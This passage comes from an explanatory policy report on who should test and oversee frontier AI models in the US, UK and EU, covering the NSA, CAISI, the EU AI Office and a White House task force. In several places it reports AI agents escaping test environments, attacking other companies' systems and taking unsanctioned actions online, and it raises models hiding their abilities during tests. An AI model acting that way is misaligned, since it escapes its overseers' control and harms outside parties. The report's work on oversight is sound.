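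Most of Gottheimer's argument concerns whether reviews should be compulsory, not who should conduct them. He said in CBS News' *N.J. Rep. Josh Gottheimer calls for artificial intelligence guardrails with bipartisan bill* that "the government, for national security purposes, should be the one testing it", and a civilian agency with cleared staff would fit that description. Another bill from him and Lawler, the Stop Rogue AI Act, would have a civilian agency, NIST, write national standards for controlling AI agents.

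The American AI Security Act went to the House Energy and Commerce and Intelligence committees. It will lapse if it does not pass before this Congress ends in January 2027, and its sponsors will probably have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) found it unclear what the new majority would do about AI. To protect their own jurisdictions, some incoming committee leaders were already lobbying against a select panel on AI.

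### Fixing flaws and exploiting them

The NSA has two missions that can conflict. It protects sensitive American networks, so it wants software makers to fix flaws in their products. It also spies on foreign networks, and for that it needs flaws that nobody has fixed. A flaw in Windows can matter to both missions, because American hospitals and foreign ministries both use Windows. The NSA's director usually also leads US Cyber Command, which conducts military operations in cyberspace.

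EternalBlue, an NSA hacking tool, shows the harm that can result when an intelligence agency keeps a software flaw secret for its own use. The tool exploited a Windows flaw that the NSA had reportedly used for more than five years without telling Microsoft. The agency told the company only when it feared that someone had stolen the tool. Microsoft issued a patch in March 2017, and the Shadow Brokers published the tool a month later. In May, hackers whom the American and British governments linked to North Korea used it in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted hospitals across England that had not installed the patch. In January 2020, by contrast, the NSA reported a serious Windows 10 flaw to Microsoft and publicly took credit for doing so.

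The government already handles this conflict through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which several agencies decide together whether to disclose a flaw or keep it secret. The White House published the current charter in November 2017. An agency that finds a flaw unknown to the public submits it to a secretariat run by the NSA. The secretariat alerts the other agencies, and any with a stake in the flaw can argue for disclosure or secrecy. The agencies weigh how widely the product is used, how likely an adversary is to find the flaw, how much damage the flaw could do and how useful it is for intelligence. If they cannot agree, a board decides, by majority vote if necessary. Its members include the CIA and the Defense Department, which contains the NSA, but also the departments of Commerce, the Treasury, Homeland Security and State. The board is supposed to review each decision to keep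 a flaw secret every year.

This arrangement is sensible for deciding about one flaw at a time, and the charter's default is disclosure. But outsiders cannot tell how well it works. The Director of National Intelligence has said that the government disclosed 39 flaws through the process in 2023, but not how many it kept secret.

Frontier models would strain the process. A model that can search whole operating systems for flaws might find more in a few days than the government disclosed that year, and someone would have to assess each one. The charter also exempts flaws covered by agreements with outside partners. If a developer's confidentiality agreement with the NSA fell under that exception, flaws found during a review might bypass the agencies that would argue for fixing them.

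The process also does not cover decisions about releasing models, which is a harder problem. The NSA might review a model that is excellent at finding flaws in routers, the devices that direct internet traffic, while the agency is secretly using some of those flaws to watch a foreign army. Once the model was on sale, router makers would use it to find and fix those flaws. The NSA's spies would have a reason to want the release delayed or the skill removed from the public version, while its cyberdefense staff might want router makers to have the model immediately. Under the American AI Security Act, the agency could settle this disagreement internally and present the result to the developer as a safety recommendation.

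No public evidence shows the NSA doing this to an AI model, but the agency has probably used a civilian standards body to serve its spying mission. In 2006 NIST approved a method, which the NSA had helped design, for generating the random numbers that encryption depends on. Cryptographers showed the following year that whoever chose certain constants in the method could have kept a secret key for predicting its output. In 2013 newspapers, citing Snowden's documents, reported that the NSA had inserted the weakness deliberately. NIST then advised people to stop using the method and later withdrew it. The NSA has never confirmed the reports. CAISI is part of NIST, so the episode is also a warning that having a civilian agency publish the results does not help much if that agency cannot check what the NSA gives it.

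The NSA also wants to use the models it would be judging. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August 2026 that it was seeking "access to all the models" on the market, according to ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba*. Its talks with companies were meant to carry out the voluntary testing programme, though Kosiba did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). But he also described a push to acquire and field AI faster, and a separate directive from June tells defence and intelligence agencies to get the most capable models to their staff quickly. The NSA would therefore face the same conflict between reviewing models and buying them as its parent department.

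### Gated access and secret expertise

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works on AI policy at OpenAI, fears that secret testing will gradually become secret control over who may use the best models. Richmond's *New OpenAI Hire Warns Government Monopoly on AI* quotes him telling the podcast *The Cognitive Revolution* that the administration was setting up "a potentially very bad future where access to frontier models is gated". He says he would object whichever party held the White House, and that he criticised the executive order when Trump signed it because intelligence agencies would run a "primarily classified" testing programme.

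Ball's employer, OpenAI, has an interest here because it makes money by selling its models widely and had to delay GPT-5.6 at the government's request. That is a reason to check his argument, but not to dismiss it. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, has also warned against restricting access, though mainly because it could undercut the president's strategy for competing with China.

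In *Locked Down*, the AI policy writer Anton Leicht explains how testing could turn into gating without anyone ordering it. In his scenario, the NSA first gains the right to see models before anyone else, then realises that it could intervene. Officials start to hear briefings about a worrying feature, and the agency takes longer over its tests or calls the company back on Monday rather than Friday, instead of openly blocking the release. Developers wait because they are afraid of provoking something worse. People outside government then get the model later, or in a weaker form, and cannot find out why.

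The events of 2026 support part of this argument, since developers did wait when officials asked them to. But the officials who intervened in June mostly worked at the White House, the Treasury and Commerce, and the NSA lost the use of Mythos. So far, politicians have been quicker than intelligence agencies to restrict access. To the NSA's credit, Ball also reports that it apparently respected Anthropic's ban on using its models for mass domestic surveillance and autonomous lethal weapons, even while the Department of War was winding down its contracts with the company.

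That evidence does not justify choosing the NSA, because politicians can work through an intelligence agency too. In June Trump made Bill Pulte, a housing official with no background in national security, acting Director of National Intelligence without Senate confirmation. According to The Bulwark, Pulte fired several political appointees in his first week. Secrecy does not make an agency that takes direction from the president's appointees any more independent of him, and it makes improper pressure harder to notice. The NSA's surveillance of Americans before Congress restricted it in 1978 is another reason for caution.

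Leicht also argues that once important information is classified, intelligence agencies can keep claiming that only they have the knowledge, security and capacity to do the work. Anyone who wants to check this claim needs a clearance and a secure room to read the evidence in. The agencies therefore win the next task partly because nobody could check how they did the last one, and they classify the new work too. Outside experts lose access to the evidence they would need to become a credible alternative.

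This seems right about model testing, though less so about hacking. There is plenty of public evidence that the NSA is skilled at breaking into networks, including the hacking tools stolen from it, but much less evidence about whether it can tell when a model is hiding its abilities during a test. Leicht points out that two private research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated OpenAI's Hugging Face attack, and that many people would have trusted an "underequipped and overconfident intelligence agency" much less.

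Few of the cleared people outside the NSA who could check its work, such as members of the intelligence committees, could tell a good evaluation from a bad one. A better check would be to give the NSA and a second evaluator the same model and compare their findings on tasks that do not need to be secret. If the NSA kept catching dangerous capabilities that the other team missed, there would be independent evidence for its claim to special expertise.

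Leicht does not want to exclude the intelligence agencies. He thinks the security risks are serious and that the government will tighten its control over AI regardless of criticism. He wants to spread the power by keeping civilian agencies involved, passing a law soon, and building up outside evaluators until they test models better than the NSA does.

### A narrower role set by statute

Congress could use the agencies' expertise without giving them power over releases. A statute could require the NSA to warn developers about foreign spies, advise them on protecting weights and test models for hacking ability, while a civilian agency received the results and decided on releases. The Advanced AI Security Readiness Act would do part of this. It would require the NSA to write security guidance and to report to the congressional intelligence committees within 180 days of enactment and again a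 year later. Gottheimer is a sponsor, so he evidently sees a use for the NSA as an adviser as well as a gatekeeper.

The statute would need to set explicit limits on the NSA. If the agency could keep a copy of every model it tested and use it in operations, its advisory role would still let it acquire models for free. Congress could require a separate contract for any use beyond testing. It could also require the NSA to tell the civilian agency when a recommendation might affect the NSA's own intelligence operations, so that someone without a stake in those operations could weigh both the recommendation and its effect on them.

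Much of the process could be public. In August 2026 a group of senators asked the administration to explain the standards it uses to decide when a model is dangerous enough to restrict, and requested an unclassified answer with a classified annex if necessary (Office of Sen. Schiff, 2026). The same division would suit NSA testing. The rules for restricting models would be public, and the details of how a model broke into a water system, for example, would go in the annex.

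Gottheimer could fairly object that this adds a step. If the NSA finds on a Friday that a model can disable a power grid, it should not have to spend the weekend persuading another department. A short emergency hold that expires unless the civilian agency renews it would deal with that case.

It is harder to make sure that the civilian agency really decides. If it cannot understand the NSA's findings, it will approve whatever the NSA recommends, and the NSA's advisory role will become control in practice. To prevent this, the civilian agency would need staff cleared to see the classified results, enough computing power to repeat the tests, and leaders willing to tell the NSA that it was wrong.

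## The case for a civilian technical agency

A civilian agency can do most of its work in public. It can publish test results, hire people without security clearances and send its director to answer questions at open hearings. Supporters also expect companies to cooperate more readily with a civilian agency than with an intelligence agency. In the United States, supporters usually mean CAISI, the testing centre inside NIST.

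### What openness offers

Suppose a hospital group is choosing a model to help run its computer systems. If CAISI has published a test showing that the model's safeguards fail easily, the hospital group can choose another, and a university laboratory can repeat the test and point out any mistakes. If the NSA ran the same test and classified the results, neither would see them.

Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, compares model testing with drug approval, vehicle safety and environmental permits. In those fields, officials publish their criteria, take public comments or keep records that courts and journalists can examine later. Hickok points out in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (2026) that Executive Order 14409 does not require even an unclassified summary for Congress. The comparison works better for criteria than for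 findings, because some findings could help attackers. A civilian agency would also have to withhold those findings, but it would not start from the assumption that everything is secret.

Hickok adds that very few foreign governments would trust the NSA to certify AI systems for their use. She cites none that have said so, but the claim is plausible because the NSA's job includes spying on some of them. A civilian tester can also compare methods with its counterparts abroad. According to Christoph's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026), the United States, Britain, the European Union, Japan and South Korea already belong to a network that develops shared approaches to evaluation.

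There is good evidence that companies will cooperate with a civilian body. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that the public never saw. The Next Web's *Five AI labs now let the US government test their models* reports that developers often handed over versions with the safeguards removed, so that testers could see what the models could do. But the companies were also hoping to avoid legislation, and the NSA got to use Mythos too, so their cooperation with CAISI does not show that they would refuse a spy agency.

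### Three agencies compared

CAISI, Britain's AI Security Institute and the European Union's AI Office are all civilian bodies that examine frontier models, but they have very different means of doing it.

| | CAISI | UK AI Security Institute | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent body | US Commerce Department | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | European Commission |
| How it gets access | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements | Legal powers, backed by fines |
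| Power over releases | None | None | Can have a model restricted or withdrawn in the EU |
| Staff | Fewer than 200 | More than 100 technical staff | About 140, of whom 40 work on AI safety |
| Money | Up to $10 million in fiscal 2026 | £100 million to start with | A share of the Commission's budget |

The figure for CAISI's staff, from The Next Web, is an upper limit. The actual number is probably much lower, since the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, wants CAISI to grow to 184.

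### CAISI's money and legal status

CAISI has no statute of its own, so a commerce secretary could reorganise or close it without asking Congress. On 25 June 2026 the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill to change that. The bill, by the California Republican Jay Obernolte, would rename the centre the Center for AI Security and Innovation and authorise $20 million a year for it from 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). An authorisation only permits spending, so Congress would still have to vote the money each year.

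CAISI has strong support in principle, but its champion, Obernolte, called the budget proposed so far too small for its duties. He offered amendments to raise it to $100 million and to lift a cap on how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire, then withdrew both because nobody yet knew the right numbers. The committee's chairman also wanted more money but did not want the question to endanger the bill.

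Outside estimates are several times higher. The Institute for Progress recommends at least $84 million a year and calls that a minimum. It notes that the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, suggested $50 million to $100 million. The Federation of American Scientists' 2025 memo *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposed an enlarged centre costing $67 million to $155 million a year, plus $155 million to $275 million to set up. All these figures come from advocates, but the groups have different politics and their estimates overlap. Even the lowest estimate is more than double what the House bill would authorise.

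Much of the setup cost would go on security. Some tests require the model's weights, which CAISI would have to protect from foreign spies. The Federation's memo therefore calls for a computing centre that is cut off from outside networks and could withstand attacks by foreign governments. The centre would not have to be large, since the memo cites an estimate of 128 to 512 advanced chips, compared with the 16,000 that Meta used to train one of its Llama models. But a secure site takes a long time to build, and without one CAISI could not safely do some of the most revealing tests.

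The Institute for Progress cares even more about CAISI's powers than about its size. It would make Commerce the lead department on frontier AI and CAISI the government's centre of expertise, with CAISI staff placed inside AI companies. The NSA would help those companies with security and share what it learns from using AI in its own work. The intelligence agencies would concentrate on foreign developers and foreign spies.

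The Institute for Progress also proposes letting CAISI sign contracts with developers to support their safety work, for instance by subsidising computing power for research teams. This would create a conflict of interest, because CAISI would have to judge whether safety programmes it had paid for worked, and a bad result would reflect poorly on its own spending. Another office could provide the funding instead.

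None of these changes would require companies to give CAISI any information. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced in July 2026, would make developers send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, was rewriting the bill in November and might go ahead without Obernolte, her co-author. Her version would add disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help build their successors.

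### Access to secrets

The strongest argument against CAISI as the lead evaluator is that it lacks the intelligence agencies' knowledge. A tester who has never seen how a foreign military attacks power grids may give the model the wrong tasks, correctly find that it fails them, and miss how it could help a real attacker.

Civilian agencies can handle secrets, however. The US Department of Energy is one, and it designs the country's nuclear weapons. CAISI could get security clearances for some of its staff and let everyone else do unclassified work. Until it had a secure site of its own, it could borrow the Energy Department's classified computers, as the Federation's memo suggests.

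Getting other agencies to share intelligence would be difficult. Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, points out that the government has no working channels for feeding classified data into an evaluation run by Commerce. She suspects that the problems of classification and distribution may be harder than gathering the intelligence was. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, also identifies a shortage of experienced staff that money alone may not fix, since almost everyone with experience of frontier models got it at a frontier developer. CAISI would be hiring from the companies it tests, and many of those hires would later go back. It would need rules to prevent new staff from testing their former employers' models and to make departing staff wait before they return.

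### Dependence on ministers

A civilian agency in a government department answers to a politician. CAISI's openness depended on its superiors' permission. In 2026 the White House removed the centre's head, Collin Burns, and officials later stopped it from publishing its model reviews, without changing any law.

Putting CAISI into law would make it harder to abolish, but would not by itself protect its director or its findings. Some of the proposals to strengthen the centre would also bring it closer to politicians. The Institute for Progress wants it to have a direct line to a cabinet member or senior White House official, and the Federation's memo would make its director the president's principal adviser on AI risks. That access would help if CAISI discovered something alarming, but it would also make it easier for the White House to pressure the director about a friendly company's model.

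Congress could reduce the danger of political suppression by requiring CAISI to publish its findings by a fixed date and to mark and explain any deletions. The commerce secretary could still suppress a report, but the public would see the missed deadline or the marked deletions.

### Britain's institute and testing by agreement

Britain shows that a government can gain access to private AI models without legal powers if it spends enough. It set up its institute in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in 2025. Developers let the institute test their models by agreement, since no statute requires them to. OpenAI counts its partnership with the institute among the arrangements that American law could build on.

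The British institute's advantage over CAISI has been its funding. The Federation's memo puts CAISI's budget at about a tenth of the institute's, but it compares an annual budget with a starting fund, so the gap in yearly spending was probably smaller. A well-funded institute can hire good researchers, which gives companies a reason to submit their models, because the tests may find problems that their own staff missed.

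This works as long as both sides want it to. A developer that expected an embarrassing result could give the institute a week instead of a month, or decline altogether, and the institute could do little except complain. Britain also has less power over American companies than their own government does. The institute's success with willing companies therefore doesn't show that it could handle an unwilling one.

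In July 2026, AI agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet during the British institute's own tests. The Institute for Progress lists the British institute with OpenAI and Anthropic as having recently reported cybersecurity incidents, and takes these incidents as a sign that companies already struggle to control new models. The British case suggests that public evaluators face the same problem. They have to give a model the chance to do dangerous things, sometimes without its usual safeguards, and can lose control of it just as a developer can.

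This is a serious objection to the idea that models are safe once the government has them. It applies at least as strongly to the NSA, which would face the same hazard and could more easily keep an accident secret. A law that has any agency test frontier models should hold that agency to the same containment rules as developers and require it to report its accidents to somebody outside the agency.

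### How the EU AI Office can compel a developer

The EU AI Office has the legal powers that the other two lack. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. For the first year the Office could only talk to developers about how they were complying. On 2 August 2026 it gained the power to enforce the rules.

If the Office suspected that a company had released a model without properly checking whether it could break into bank networks, it would normally begin by requesting information under Article 91 of the Act. It might ask for the records of the company's hacking tests. The Office must give the legal basis and purpose of the request, specify what the company must supply and by when, and warn of fines for false or incomplete answers, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI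 Act Investigatory Powers*.

If the records do not settle the matter, the Office can test the model under Article 92. It must first consult the AI Board, on which the member states sit. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations*, the Office may test only if the information it received was insufficient to judge compliance, or if it is investigating a "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models. An alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists can prompt a systemic-risk investigation. The Office may also hold a structured dialogue with the company about its internal tests before asking for access.

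Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, access can include the source code, the weights and the computers that run the model, and can extend to everything the company's own employees can reach. The Commission can also make the company switch off any logging that would record what the testers do. Otherwise the company could study the tests and train its next model to pass them.

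The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the work. It has to consider whether they have had contracts with any developer in at least the previous twelve months, and the company may object to the Commission's choice. This is a sensible protection against bias, but applying it strictly could exclude some of the best candidates. Organisations such as METR and Apollo Research know frontier models well because they have worked with the developers.

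If the evaluation shows that the model can break into banks and that the safeguards are weak, Article 93 lets the Commission demand that the company reduce the risk or, in the most extreme case, restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The company can offer commitments instead, which the Commission can make legally binding. Christoph compares this to European competition law, where companies often settle a case by promising to change their behaviour.

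The last step is a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before imposing one, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings, give it at least 21 days to reply and let it see the documents behind the findings. Commentators disagree about the maximum for a company that refuses to provide information or access. Christoph gives 1% or €7.5 million, and Mondaq gives the full 3% or €15 million. The Act as adopted in 2024 supports Mondaq's figure, because Article 101 lists such refusals with the other offences.

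In an emergency, the Commission can act before it opens proceedings for a fine. If it sees an apparent breach and a risk of serious damage, it can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the European market. CAISI's supporters in Congress have not proposed giving it a power this strong. But the Commission has to give written grounds and follow a procedure, and Anthropic got neither in June when Commerce cut off its models.

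### What the EU AI Office has done so far

The Office sent its first formal requests in late August 2026. Mondaq dates them to 29 August, while *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers, gives 24 August. One set asked about security, outside testing and how companies monitor their models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data.

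The requests were headed "Simple request for information", so it is unclear whether companies had to answer. Under the part of the Act that covers AI systems rather than models, a company may ignore a simple request and risks a fine only for a misleading answer. Mondaq treats the requests to model developers as binding. The question has not mattered much so far because the companies that received the safety questions replied.

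On 6 November the Office sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that had escaped their test environments and attacked other companies. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told reporters in Lisbon that both companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. The Commission wanted to know how many incidents had occurred, which models were involved and which incidents had happened in Europe. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she also said that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

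No reporting duty can fill that gap. The Office would have to use its power to evaluate models or put people inside the companies, and it seems to be considering the second option. The European Commission's *Call for participants* invites experts to a workshop on embedded evaluations of the most capable models.

The Office may also lack authority over the incidents that worry it most. The Act largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and some specialists think this exemption covers the attacks by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents. But a Commission official argued that the Act can apply when a model breaks out of a test and affects the European market, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. If the specialists are right, Europe's strongest monitoring powers begin too late to cover accidents inside a developer's laboratory.

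Staffing is another constraint. Before enforcement began, Agence Europe reported that only 40 of the Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended having at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models alone. Recent changes to the Act have added to the Office's work by putting it in charge of many AI products whose makers also built the underlying model.

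So far the Office has asked questions and studied the answers. By early November it had not announced a model evaluation or a fine, and Virkkunen said then that enforcement always begins with requests for information. Three months is too short a time to call the Office timid, but nobody has yet seen its most intrusive powers work.

Politics can affect European enforcement too. The AI Office is part of the Commission, and Virkkunen is also responsible for Europe's technological sovereignty. An American developer facing a fine might reasonably wonder whether the Commission was trying to protect safety or European competitors. The developer can test that suspicion because it has the right to see the evidence and reply to it.

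### Compulsory tests without a veto

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published on the day Trump signed his executive order, proposes something between CAISI's voluntary agreements and the European system. Once CAISI had the staff and equipment, the most capable models would have to go through a CAISI evaluation before public release. CAISI would examine what each model can do, how well its safeguards work and what risk remains. It would then recommend changes, but could not block the release.

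The developer would decide how to respond to CAISI's findings, and would have to publish both the findings and its response. Suppose CAISI found that a model gave useful help with a nerve agent and recommended a stricter filter. The company could release the model without the filter, but would have to tell the public that it had rejected the advice. It might also lose customers, and if someone later used the model to kill people, a court might hold the refusal against it. OpenAI's proposal would also bar federal agencies from using frontier models that had not had a recognised safety evaluation.

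OpenAI would benefit from this design, since it would keep control over its releases. It also wants the federal law to replace state laws on the same risks. But the proposal has merit because officials could not use a safety review to block a product and pressure its developer, as they could with a veto. The developer would also have the duty to publish, so the White House could not suppress a bad result just by telling CAISI to keep quiet. The White House could still try to classify the findings, so a statute would have to limit its ability to do so.

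Khan's main criticism is that the test would bind companies only as far as CAISI had the capacity to carry it out. Under OpenAI's plan, a developer could release its model without penalty if the centre missed its deadline. If five developers submitted models in the same month and CAISI had only enough people for two thorough reviews, it could do five hurried ones or let three models go out without a finished evaluation. A developer that expected a bad result would have a reason to submit its model when CAISI was busiest.

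The American AI Security Act has a similar deadline rule, which stops the NSA from delaying a release forever. The rule is less useful in OpenAI's plan, because CAISI could not stop a release anyway. Khan suggests a limited extension instead of automatic permission, which would be a better default if CAISI could use it only once for each model. She also warns Congress against cancelling state laws before CAISI is ready, which could leave the country with no working rules for several years.

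More money would ease the capacity problem, but not the other weakness Khan identifies. Publicity and lawsuits work fairly well against harms that a company can pay for afterwards, but they are little use if a model helps someone start an epidemic. Eight days after OpenAI's proposal, Anthropic instead proposed a testing system modelled on aviation safety, in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed.

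A veto would make it harder for NIST to develop technical standards. Companies send engineers to help write them partly because NIST is not a regulator and cannot punish companies for what they reveal. If CAISI could block a product worth billions of dollars, a company's lawyers would want to approve everything its engineers told the centre. Companies might also try to write standards that their own models met and their rivals' models did not.

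This is a good reason to deny CAISI the veto, but a weaker reason to keep its tests voluntary. Since 2002, a federal law has let NIST investigate serious building failures and subpoena evidence, while others decide whether to change building codes. Builders and engineers still work with NIST on standards. This shows that a standards body can demand evidence without becoming the enforcer, though model testing would be a harder case because it would happen before every major release rather than after a rare disaster.

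Congress could therefore make CAISI's tests mandatory and let another part of government stop a release only after CAISI had found in writing that the model was dangerous. Under such a rule, Commerce could not have cut off Anthropic's models in June 2026 unless the evaluators had first signed a finding that the models were dangerous.

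## The case for a coordinating office

A coordinating office would bring together what different agencies know about AI developers, settle disputes between those agencies, and advise the president or prime minister. It would not collect anything from companies itself. Supporters point out that the relevant experts are spread across agencies. In the United States, CAISI's staff test models, NSA analysts follow foreign hackers, scientists at the Energy Department's laboratories understand nuclear weapons, and CISA's advisers deal with the companies that run power and water systems.

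Suppose an AI agent escapes from a developer's test and breaks into a hospital's network. CISA could warn other hospitals, but its staff might not know how the agent works. CAISI's testers might have seen the same technique a month earlier. The FBI might be treating the break-in as the work of a foreign gang. An official who heard from all three could work out within hours that they were looking at the same event.

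Agencies also need someone to settle disputes like the one in spring 2026 over who should test models. But the people who run a coordinating office can have ambitions too. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, was a contender in that dispute, although Congress created his office to coordinate cybersecurity policy.

Supporters also argue that an office with few powers can do little harm. This is true of some kinds of abuse, since officials cannot search users' chat logs or leak model weights that they do not have. The argument is less convincing about favouritism and political pressure. Cairncross cannot regulate AI developers, yet he was reportedly among the officials who told CAISI in June to stop publishing its model reviews. He did not need legal power over companies to do that, because CAISI's managers worked for the same president.

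### Three possible locations

In 2023 the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, published an early comparison of places to put a new AI authority, the *AI Governance Authority Options Memo*. The memo is now mostly of historical interest because it predates the AI Safety Institute and concerns regulating high-consequence uses of AI, not monitoring developers. The proposed authority would have helped decide which uses counted as high-consequence and sent each tool to the right regulator for review. But the memo's arguments about where to put the authority also apply to monitoring.

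The first option was a new standalone agency. Its staff would build up expertise and institutional memory, and could look across all sectors without being distracted by other duties. But it would be the slowest and most expensive choice, because it would need its own lawyers, computer systems and personnel office. The Project worried that the agency would either duplicate the work of regulators who knew their own industries or do so much of that work first that the regulators would merely rubber-stamp the results.

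An office inside an existing body, such as the Commerce Department or the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), would be quicker to set up and could use its host's legal powers. However, the host might steer the office towards its own priorities, and other agencies might not accept it as neutral. CAISI had a similar problem in 2026, when national security aides treated it as part of a rival department.

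The remaining option, and the one most like a coordinating office, was a unit in the Executive Office of the President, the offices that work directly for the White House. The Project thought this unit would be more neutral and would leave regulation to the specialists, since it could not regulate anyone itself. The drawback was that it could not order independent agencies such as the FTC to follow its guidance.

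That drawback matters less than it did in 2023. In February 2025 Trump ordered independent agencies to submit their significant regulations to the White House for review. In October 2026 he made the FTC's chairman one of the leaders of a White House task force on AI.

The memo also covers staffing, which is harder for a small office than for a large agency. Fellows on loan from companies would bring up-to-date knowledge, but they might see a competitor's secrets and then return to their old employer. Part-time contractors would be cheaper, but might not work enough hours to review carefully. The Project also considered a federally funded research centre, a type of nonprofit that works mainly for the government. It would keep its experts longer and have fewer conflicts of interest, though it might not save money.

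### A civilian hub for threat assessment

Eighteen months later, Schmidt and three co-authors published a more ambitious plan, *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024). It called for the government to be able to judge two dangers for itself. The first was what hostile governments or terrorists could do with the most advanced models, and the second was loss of control of a highly capable model whose aims did not match those of its makers.

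This would require evaluators to do more than test products before release. They would have to push the best available models to do what an enemy might train them to do, and sometimes build models designed to cause harm. Zelikow and colleagues compare this work with vaccine research, in which scientists have to handle dangerous pathogens. They argue that companies are badly placed to do it alone, because it is unlikely to be profitable and they lack the government's secret intelligence.

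They therefore proposed an intermediary between companies and governments. Its staff would work both inside and outside the frontier companies, draw on classified information and protect the companies' intellectual property. The intermediary would give regulators relevant information but would not regulate the industry itself. It would stay independent of regulators, partly because it would serve several allied countries, each with its own regulators. It would not decide whether a model's benefits justified its risks, which was a matter for democratic governments.

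As with NIST, this separation from enforcement might make companies more candid. But the evaluators would still share some of what they learned with regulators, so a company's engineers would want to know in advance what information regulators would receive.

Zelikow and colleagues accepted that the civilian AI safety institutes in Washington and London should stay in charge. A presidential memorandum of October 2024 had made the American institute a hub that could do classified work with the security agencies, and officials in both capitals preferred civilian leadership. They were "reluctant to second-guess these choices." They also saw practical advantages in civilian leadership, because national security rules tend to obstruct work with allies, and many of the best AI researchers are foreigners who would need to believe that they were making more than one country safer.

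This is a cautious endorsement, and it rests more on judgement than on evidence, since the institutes were barely a year old. It still carries some weight because its authors cannot easily be accused of neglecting security. Zelikow ran the staff of the 9/11 Commission, and Jason Matheny, another of the four, had led technology and national security policy at the White House. But their hub would have tested models itself as well as coordinating the work of others. Executive Order 14409 later moved away from civilian leadership.

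### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026, days after six companies signed the White House accord on self-regulation, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal work on AI. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that its four leaders answer to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* describes the full-time jobs all four already have. Three of them also got a committee to run, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*.

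| Leader | Main job | Work in the Force | What the main job brings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jay Clayton, chair | Director of National Intelligence | Carrying out the accord, with Cairncross | Oversight of the intelligence agencies |
| Andrew Ferguson | Chairman of the FTC | Law enforcement and responsibility | Power to demand documents and sue companies |
| Emil Michael | Under secretary and technology chief at the Department of War | Incident reporting and response | Influence over the military's use of AI |
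| Scott Kupor | Director of the Office of Personnel Management | Critical infrastructure | Influence over federal hiring |

The Force is formally a coordinating office, since it has no power of its own to collect information. But its leaders hold considerable powers in their other jobs. If Ferguson learned at a meeting of the Force that a developer had hidden a security failure, he could demand the documents through the FTC. None of the four leaders comes from CAISI's parent department.

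The wider membership includes the vice president and the secretaries of defence and the Treasury. Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar* lists David Sacks and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice as outside participants.

The leaders adopted a charter at their first official meeting on 15 October. It gives the group 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the federal government should be responsible for. According to the Hindustan Times, citing the Wall Street Journal, the charter requires the group to review how companies report hacks and other incidents and to recommend a stronger federal response "under existing authorities". Officials said industry would remain mainly responsible for managing the risks.

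The Force also asked the president's science advisers to study cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". Sacks, who co-chairs the advisers, will lead the study. NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks* adds that the group plans to consult civil liberties advocates as well as developers, and that it did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting. The group's remit still includes possible steps by Congress, according to Yeni Şafak's *White House forms task force to assess AI risks*.

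Relying on existing law can still give the government strong powers. Zelikow and colleagues noted in 2024 that the Defense Production Act, which Biden used to require reports from AI developers, gave the president broad authority to find out what AI companies were doing. Congress has to renew the Act periodically, but while it is in force, a president might not need a new statute to compel disclosure.

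Michael's committee shows how a coordinating office can start to collect information. Michael is to design a system through which developers warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. A company that reported a new jailbreak could help the government alert others with the same weakness. But the Force would regularly receive sensitive information from companies, and the official in charge would come from a department that buys AI and had been in a contract dispute with Anthropic. A negotiator who had read a developer's incident reports would know where that developer was vulnerable. Forbidding officials to use the reports in procurement would reduce that risk.

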